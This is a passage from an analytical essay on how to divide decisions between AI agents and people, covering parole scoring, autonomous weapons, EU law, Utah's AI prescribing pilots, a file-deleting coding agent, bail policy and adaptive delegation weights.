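The right to contest a decision requires people to hear appeals, though the decision itself can come from a machine that gives usable reasons. Even if a second AI system would be more accurate than a person, it may repeat the first one's errors, and a prisoner who thinks the first system is wrong has little reason to accept an AI's ruling on the appeal. Human reviewers will also overturn some correct decisions, but they are more likely to help on appeal than in routine checks, because the prisoner can give them facts that the machine didn't have.

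### Judgment by an equal

In 2019 the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgment with an argument they expected to hold however much machines improved. They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror and a defendant both know that the juror could one day be on trial. No court can send an AI agent to prison, so an agent can't be open to judgment in the same way.

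A juror might judge worse than a machine and still be the right one to decide, because the defendant would be judged by a fellow citizen. Liability, appeals and published rules can't replace that relation, so this argument requires a person to decide the case. It differs from the claim that people judge better when they have something to lose, which is about accuracy.

The argument from equality therefore has to justify 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases. Some of those mistakes would keep people in prison who would have done no harm, and it is hard to justify that to them on grounds of equality. The reversal of roles is also mostly theoretical, since few parole board members come before a parole board themselves. Legislators who write a points score are subject to the law too, so the prisoner arguably already lives under rules made by equals.

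The argument still has some force where the state punishes people, but almost none for designing a drug or approving a refund, where nobody passes judgment on anyone. Even for parole, it may require a person only to refuse release, so an agent could release prisoners by itself. Pennsylvania's board refused about 15% of prisoners, and at that rate people would decide about 150 of every 1,000 cases. The authority could also let prisoners choose between a person and the agent, but most would presumably choose whichever was more lenient.

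### Setting and revising the goals

Someone has to choose the measures before anyone can call an agent more accurate on all of them. Cox argues that the Better Decision Argument rests on the assumption that we know what "better" means. People can know all the facts and still be unsure what they ought to do, and Cox thinks it is dangerous for designers who are unsure to build one answer into a machine.

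Suppose a parole board thinks it 60% likely that a failed release is four times as bad as a needless year in prison, and 40% likely that it is nine times as bad. If the designers pick the likelier answer, the agent will release anyone whose risk of failure is below 20%. If they average the two answers, a failed release counts as $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6$ times as bad, and the threshold falls to $1/7$, or about 14%. A prisoner with a 15% risk would be released under the first policy but not the second. Averaging is only one way to handle such doubt, but designers don't have to hardwire a single answer, and picking the likelier one ignores how bad it would be to be wrong.

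Li and colleagues conclude that people must authorize and revise the goals of any AI system that serves human purposes, although machines can do the routine checking and the work itself. Someone also has to check that an agent still serves the goal, and the agent's own log may not be enough. The entry "disciplinary record checked, no violations" looks the same whether the agent opened the right prisoner's record or his namesake's. To tell the difference, a checker needs information from outside the log. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart such checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least $p$ when all earlier steps were right, then $L$ steps in a row are right with probability at least $p^L$. To keep that probability at or above a target $\tau$, the number of steps between checks can be at most

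$$L = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p}, \quad \text{rounded down.}$$

With 99% reliability per step and a target of 90%, the agent needs a check at least every 10 steps. Software could do most of these checks, for instance by comparing prisoner numbers.

People have reasons to keep authority over goals even if a machine also reasons better about them. One is that an adviser doesn't gain the right to decide by giving better advice. Voters can hear an expert's case for a policy and reject it, and a legislature could do the same with an agent's case for a new threshold. Keeping the authority also lets people reverse a choice that turns out badly.

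However, that authority can exist only in name if people never see individual cases, because they may not notice what their threshold does to prisoners. They should therefore regularly read a sample of files, including refusals. This argument requires people to set and revisit the rule, but not to apply it.

### Lethal targeting

Weapons are a hard case because nobody can appeal a killing. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Suppose one can tell soldiers from civilians better than any person can. Davidovic argues that where human control belongs depends on what it is for:

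- If the purpose is safety, people belong wherever they reduce mistakes, which only evidence can settle. Sometimes there is no time for them at all, as when a ship has to defend itself against a swarm of drones.
- If the purpose is responsibility, a clear assignment in advance can be enough. The commander who sends the weapon into an area could bear it, or the state that owns the weapon.
- If the purpose is dignity, most accounts require a person to be the last link before each death, because they hold that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

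With such an accurate weapon, dignity would be the only remaining reason to have a person approve every strike. But if human approval raised the number of civilians killed in 100 strikes from 8 to 12, four more people would die so that a person could make the final choice. Their claim to live seems stronger than anyone's claim to have a person, not a machine, decide to kill them.

Such figures are unreliable in practice because armies often can't establish whom they killed. That uncertainty is a better reason than dignity to keep people involved. A weapon can also correctly identify a lawful target and still do something a decent soldier would not, such as shoot the bathing enemy in the earlier example.

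Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, hold that moral responsibility for life-and-death decisions should stay with people, but they also consider having AI control humans. In one version, only a person could order a strike, but a machine could block it. If people mistakenly ordered 10 attacks on civilians and the machine blocked 8, 2 would go ahead. This would satisfy the demand for a human decision and use the machine's accuracy, though the machine would also block some lawful strikes.

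However, a person at the end of the chain may have little left to decide. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents that combine battlefield data. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number of vehicles. An agent could interpret the discrepancy, send another sensor to look, and decide when it had enough evidence to recommend a target. The officer would see only the resulting assessment. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic.

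Commanders have always relied on analysts to interpret reports, so the problem isn't entirely new. But an officer can question an analyst, and the analyst is accountable for a careless report. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far militaries have adopted such agents. Even so, the argument is a serious objection to any rule that counts final human approval as control.

Governments haven't agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred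 voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. An advocacy coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a deal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Its president told the UN Security Council on November 24 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition. A treaty that used it without stating what the control is for could therefore be read as requiring a person to approve every strike, or only a commander to choose where to send the weapon.

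### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bank that lets a formula alone reject loan applicants needs an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent. The article then works mainly as a right of appeal, because an applicant who consented can still explain their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

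Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running, with measures that fit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. It generally doesn't require a person to make each decision, and it doesn't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and law enforcement. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on medical ethics, calls the act necessary but not sufficient for patients, because it focuses on whether a system is safe to operate and is addressed mainly to the system's providers and deployers.

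Some rules outside Europe require more. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that Canada required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk AI. Washington State let its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

Green surveyed 41 such policies, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and found that they assume people can do the checking. Most research suggests that people can't do it reliably. Green argues that the policies then make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to the employees who operate them. The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a similar risk, since a bank might try to escape the restriction by having an employee sign off on every rejection.

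The evidence on overrides mostly supports Green's criticism where a person has to check each prediction, although the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did catch many of their tool's errors. The criticism applies only to people judging a particular result when a system produces it, not to people setting the rules, bearing liability or hearing an appeal that brings new facts.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public review and approval. That is much better than assuming a supervisor will catch the mistakes. But Green would also bar an algorithm from a human decision process unless evidence showed both that the oversight was effective and that the algorithm improved people's decisions. A very accurate agent could fail that test because its supervisors had nothing useful to add. The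 agency should then be allowed to show that the agent does better without them.

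## From the record to a division of decisions

Whether an agent does better without a supervisor depends on the decision. The general arguments for machines and for people both rest on premises that hold for some decisions and fail for others.

### The argument for machine autonomy

1. On the decisions researchers have studied, mechanical combination matches or beats experts.
2. The decisions that institutions now want to give to AI agents are like those.
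3. AI agents share the advantages of mechanical combination.
4. Whoever decides more accurately should decide.
5. So AI agents should make these decisions.

Premise 1 is mostly true. Only 8 of Grove's 136 studies clearly favored the expert, and direct comparisons on reoffending favor the tools. Medical diagnosis is the main exception. Doctors did better in about a third of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, partly because of where each side set its threshold.

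The likeness in premise 2 holds for a parole board's risk estimate, which is the task Burgess's score performed. It fails for open-ended work, such as writing a release plan or working through a file one document at a time, because the studies didn't test such work. The argument most needs the premise to hold for open-ended work, since that is largely what people want agents for.

Premise 3 is false of an agent as people usually run it, because its answers vary and nobody has fitted it to past cases of the kind it will judge. An institution can make the premise roughly true by keeping the model and its instructions unchanged and testing them on cases with known outcomes. But then the test results are the evidence for using the agent, and the 136 studies add little to that evidence.

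Premise 4 is too simple. The more accurate decider can do more harm if its mistakes are more serious, and a correct forecast may not identify an action that helps. Accurate advice can also have no effect if people ignore it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave some caseworkers for unemployed people a tool recommending the program with the best estimated effect for each person. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so the study did not establish whether following it would have helped.

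A weaker conclusion still holds. If someone records the outcome that matters, and a fixed procedure predicts it better in new cases of the same kind than the people now deciding, an institution should use the procedure's predictions by default. The procedure could be a points score or an AI agent. This conclusion covers only predictions, so it doesn't justify letting an agent act on them.

### The argument for human judgment

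1. Ambiguous, high-stakes decisions require a certain capacity, such as practical wisdom or concern about what a mistake would do.
2. Only human beings, who have bodies and something to lose, have this capacity.
3. People in fact use it well in such decisions.
4. So people should make them.

Premise 1 combines several different difficulties. If a record is missing, someone has to be able to find it, but settling a dispute about goals takes authority, which is different from good judgment. The premise is most plausible for jobs like commanding a fire crew, where someone has to recognize a situation and think of a plan at once.

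Premise 2 looks doubtful now that driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Machines still miss things most people would notice, as Waymo's cars did at the freeway closure. But that failure of a particular system doesn't show that only a body could prevent it.

Defenders of human judgment seldom state premise 3, although their conclusion depends on it. The evidence varies by job. Nurses' worries improved predictions of which patients would deteriorate, and hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when their tool had understated a family's risk. But about 90% of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Those judges may well have had practical wisdom, but their short hearings gave them little chance to use it.

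People should still keep the parts of a decision where they have a demonstrated advantage, mostly noticing facts and raising an alarm. They should also choose the goals and answer for the results, for reasons that don't depend on accuracy. This is consistent with the weaker conclusion about machines, because the two conclusions concern different parts of the same decision.

### Six questions about a decision

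An institution can work out who should do which part by asking:

1. Does anyone record the outcome? If not, nobody can show that either the machine or the person decides better.
2. Is there a tested rule? A short formula is cheaper than an agent and easier to contest, so an agent should have to beat the formula as well as the experts.
3. Does the agent beat that rule on fresh cases? These must be cases that neither the rule's makers nor the model's developer used.
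4. Can someone undo a mistake? If so, the institution can let the agent act and check afterward. Otherwise the check has to come first.
5. Who sees facts that the machine lacks? That person needs a way to enter them, and the power to stop the action when a fact is decisive.
6. Who must answer for the result? Whoever it is needs the power to change the system or shut it down.

Where no tested rule exists, the agent should be compared with whatever the institution would do without it. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers, where the existing priority rules combined several aims, such as favoring people with local ties and people with health needs. An agent that predicted one outcome better than those rules might drop the other aims without anyone having decided to give them up.

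The answers often differ for different parts of a decision. For the four decisions discussed below, they suggest these divisions:

| Decision | Gathering facts | Combining them | Acting | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole risk | Interviewer, with an agent fetching records | Tested formula | Agent drafts the order and an officer issues it | Threshold, appeals, power to stop a release |
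| Acne treatment | Patient's answers and photos | AI system, within a short list of drugs | AI system | Severe cases, side effects, sample checks |
| Deleting files | Agent | Fixed rule separates recoverable from permanent deletions | Agent moves files to the trash | Approval of permanent deletions |
| Bail policy | Researchers and agents | Voters or legislators | Officials | The choice itself |

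### Parole risk scoring

Parole decisions have a recorded, though imperfect, outcome, and tested rules predict it better than unaided judgment does. Language models have usually predicted reoffending worse than the alternatives, so for now a formula should combine the information.

An authority that wanted to test a newer agent would need many cases. Suppose the agent predicts correctly for 73% of prisoners and the formula for 70%, and their predictions differ for 15%. Then only the agent is right in 9% of cases, and only the formula is right in 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard significance test, the authority needs about 1,300 released prisoners with known outcomes. Pennsylvania's board released about 630 people in eight months in the late 1970s. At that pace, it would take 17 months to release enough people and two more years to learn how the last of them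 did. Testing on old files would be much faster, if the authority could be sure that the model had not been trained on them.

A confirmed threat against a named person should still stop a release, but the board needs to watch how often its members override the formula. The records eventually show mistaken releases but not mistaken holds, so the board could require a written reason for each hold that overrides the formula and have a different member review the evidence after 60 days.

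An agent could fetch missing records, draft the release order and book the first appointment with a parole officer. A mistaken release is hard to undo, so the software should keep the agent from issuing the order until an officer has checked that it names the right prisoner. That check takes a minute and requires no prediction. The board would be responsible for the threshold and its choice of formula.

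### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system can write a patient's first prescription for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates an acne severity score. The app treats only mild to moderate acne and refers other cases to a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that clinicians take over when a patient needs anything other than a topical drug or doesn't improve.

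Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
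- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

The company can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

Acne is a sensible place to start. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can stop using it, so in most cases a review a few days later is soon enough. The weakest part of the plan is its measure of success. Agreement with physicians shows that the system prescribes as they would, but not that patients' skin improves. A system that prescribed better than physicians would score lower because it disagreed with them. Neither target compares the AI with a simple table that matches treatments to severity scores. The company checks on patients every week, so it could publish how many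 improve.

Agreement is also a noisy measure, as Utah's earlier pilot shows. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It sent the other 28% to a physician, who thought this was appropriate 69% of the time and too cautious otherwise. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians wanted more information before about 65 of the recommended renewals and thought the system had been too cautious about 87 others. Overall, they agreed with it about 85% of the time.

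ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that agreement on renewals rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician's review. The same recommendations would fail a 95% target with one reviewer and pass it with two. The acne pilot has two reviewers from the start. If each agrees with 96% of prescriptions and their objections are unrelated, both will agree with about 92% and at least one will agree with nearly all. The state should decide how to count agreement before it sees the results.

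The renewal pilot also shows how an institution can handle facts that a machine lacks. The system relies mainly on a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), this record leaves out information such as laboratory results, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay. The pilot handles these omissions largely through fixed rules. The system can renew only about 190 drugs, and the list excludes controlled substances and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. In May, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots answer questions about bleeding before each refill, with any "yes" sent to a physician.

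Under these rules, the AI handles ordinary cases and people handle those that someone could recognize in advance as dangerous. The AI may still lack a patient's full record, which the memorandum defends by pointing out that pharmacists and busy clinics also renew prescriptions without one. This is the right comparison because a patient who can't use the system may get a hurried renewal or none. However, the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illnesses, which these drugs treat. The office chose not to require a full medical record, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note why some refuse.

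Both pilots had to settle who is responsible for a mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the acne pilot, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for running the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has accepted liability too, but that one of its physicians will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone. This gives a patient who gets a bad prescription someone to complain to, but it would be unfair to blame a physician who never saw the case.

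In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot because renewals require a fresh assessment of the patient. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system without the scrutiny the system first received. The acne agreement offers some protection because all parties must consent in writing to any change to the approved plan. The company's medical adviser hopes to lower the minimum age from 18 to 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with acne creams in adults would be little evidence of safety with birth control, where a wrong prescription could cause a blood clot.

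### What a clean record can show

A target of no serious adverse events sounds strict, but a small pilot can easily meet it by luck. If the true failure rate is $p$ and cases are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

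| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of such a record if 1 case in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A clean record for the first 500 acne patients would therefore still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 in 1,000. That may be good enough if the worst likely failure is a bad rash, but not if it is a death. In the renewal pilot, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A clean record for all 1,250 would lower the limit to about 2.4 in 1,000.

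These limits assume that someone would notice every failure. If reviewers notice only half of them, the true failure rate after 500 cases without a known failure could be as high as about 1.2%. The limits also apply only to the mix of patients in the pilot. If 10 of the 500 have a rare skin condition and all do well, the failure rate among such patients could still be as high as 26%. If the company replaces the model after 400 patients, the count should start again unless there is evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.

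Testing the 95% agreement target on 100 patients is similarly imprecise. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has a 29% chance of winning agreement in at least 95 of 100 cases. A system with a true rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of falling short. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake.

Sampling after the pilot can find a recurring fault, but slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong in a way that patients don't report. A random 10% sample each month will miss all 10 about 35% of the time. The chance of missing them three months in a row is about 4%, but by then 30 patients have had a wrong prescription. A hospital that couldn't accept this would have to check more cases or prevent the fault with a fixed rule.

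### A coding agent asked to delete files

A programmer asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent finds 40 gigabytes of old files in a folder called "results_old" and has to decide whether to delete them. It can see their names, sizes and dates. The programmer may know that the folder holds the only copy of a year's measurements.

The agent should ask before deleting files when $pL > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the deletion is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $c$ is the loss from interrupting someone to ask. Suppose a question takes the programmer half a minute to answer. If files stay in the trash for 30 days and take a minute to restore, the agent should move them there without asking, because even if the move is certain to be wrong, undoing it takes only half a minute more than answering the question. If the deletion is permanent and the measurements would take 100 hours to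 redo, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 12,000.

An agent can't estimate such small chances reliably, so a fixed rule should determine when it asks for approval. The rule could let the agent delete temporary files it created and move anything else to the trash, but require approval to empty the trash. The agents in Pochampally's tests followed written policies almost perfectly, but the operator should still enforce this rule by withholding permission for permanent deletion.

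The approval step works only if the programmer reads the request. Someone who gets 50 requests a day will soon approve them without looking. One weekly request that lists the largest folders and marks those with no backup would probably catch more mistakes. Automatic backups are better still, since they make most otherwise permanent losses recoverable and don't depend on anyone's attention.

Evidence also arrives much faster here than in parole. A company whose agents delete 10,000 files a week can count how many of them users restore within a month, then loosen or tighten the rule. Whoever set the agent's permissions should answer for the files that nobody can restore.

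### A choice between two bail policies

Some decisions are made only once, so neither a person nor a machine can have a track record on them. For example, a state might have to choose between keeping cash bail and replacing it with algorithmic risk assessments. New Jersey has adopted such assessments, while California voters rejected a similar proposal, Proposition 25, which advocacy groups had criticized for inaccuracy and bias in its algorithms.

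Suppose forecasters agree that the change would jail 1,000 fewer people a year but lead to between 5 and 40 more violent crimes. A voter who thinks one violent crime is as bad as $w$ people in jail should support the change if it causes fewer than $1{,}000/w$ extra crimes:

| Voter's $w$ | Supports the change if extra crimes are below | What the forecast implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Support |
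| 50 | 20 | Depends on the true number |
| 500 | 2 | Oppose |

A better forecast could change only the middle voter's mind. An AI agent that narrowed the range to between 5 and 15 crimes would therefore be useful, but the voters would still disagree. It would also be hard to know whether to believe the agent, because the state hasn't tried the policy and AI has been relatively weak at forecasting the effects of untried policies.

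People on the ground also know things a forecast may miss. Liu and colleagues warn that judges and other officials who disagree with a reform's goals may ignore the algorithm's output. Someone who has talked to the judges may have a better idea of how likely that is than an agent that has only read the bill.

Voters or their representatives should make this choice because they have the authority to settle disputed goals and will live with the result. Agents can do much of the preparation, such as collecting results from other states, checking the forecasters' arithmetic, and writing the best case for each side. A legislature could also make the decision easier to reverse by trying the new system in ten counties chosen at random. That would turn part of a one-time choice into a comparison with a recorded outcome, although people jailed during the trial couldn't get that time back.

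### Adjusting authority as evidence comes in

An institution that has divided a decision once will have to revise the division as the evidence changes. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes doing this with an adjustable weight. At each decision, the institution has the AI's recommendation, $u^{AI}$, and a reference recommendation, $u^{Ref}$, from a process it has already validated. It acts on a mixture of the two:

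$$u = \alpha\,u^{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{Ref}.$$

The institution ignores the AI when $\alpha = 0$ and follows it completely when $\alpha = 1$. The weight $\alpha$ depends on evidence, such as the AI's validation history, and on how much harm a mistake could do. The AI's stated confidence doesn't raise the weight by itself, which is sensible because a model can be confidently wrong.

A simplified version shows how the weight could move. If the errors of the two recommendations are unrelated, the best weight for the AI is

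$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_{Ref}^2}{\sigma_{AI}^2+\sigma_{Ref}^2},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of that source's errors. With typical errors of 10 points for the AI and 15 for the reference, the AI gets a weight of 0.69. If an upgrade makes the AI worse and its typical error rises to 20, its weight should fall to 0.36.

Dixon compared the full adaptive method with five simpler policies in simulations, including a fixed weight and a threshold based on the AI's confidence. The adaptive method scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved quickly toward the reference did better. These results are less impressive because the adaptive method is designed to maximize the measure Dixon used to score the policies. Dixon describes the method's investment performance in a replay of past financial markets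 only as competitive.

The mixture suits quantities, such as how much of a stock to buy. It can't apply directly to releasing a prisoner or deleting a file, because those are yes-or-no decisions. An authority could mix the risk estimates and then apply its threshold, but the choice of weight would decide some cases. If the AI estimates a prisoner's risk at 10% and the points score gives 25%, a weight of 0.4 on the AI's estimate gives 19% and a weight of 0.3 gives 20.5%. A board that releases anyone below 20% would release him under the first weight and hold him under the second, so it should publish the weight along with the threshold.

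*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) measures how independently an agent works on each task, without prescribing how independent it should be. It distinguishes authority, the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, how independently the agent makes them in practice. An institution needs to track both, because supervisors may approve nearly everything an agent recommends, as Pennsylvania's parole board did with its interviewers' recommendations.

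They tested their score in a simulated supply chain in which each company orders beer from the next one up, from the shop to the factory. More autonomy lowered costs for companies near the factory and raised them for companies near the customer, and the overall link was weak. This suggests that an organization shouldn't give all its agents the same freedom just because they run on the same model, though one simulated game can't show which real tasks suit independent agents.

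Utah's stages are cruder than either scheme but much easier for the public to follow, since anyone can ask which stage a company has reached and what it must do to reach the next. The company's announced targets cover only the loosening of oversight, while Dixon's weight can fall as well as rise. The state could add rules for tightening it again, such as restoring physician approval for the next 100 patients after one serious adverse event, two months below 90% agreement, or a change of model.
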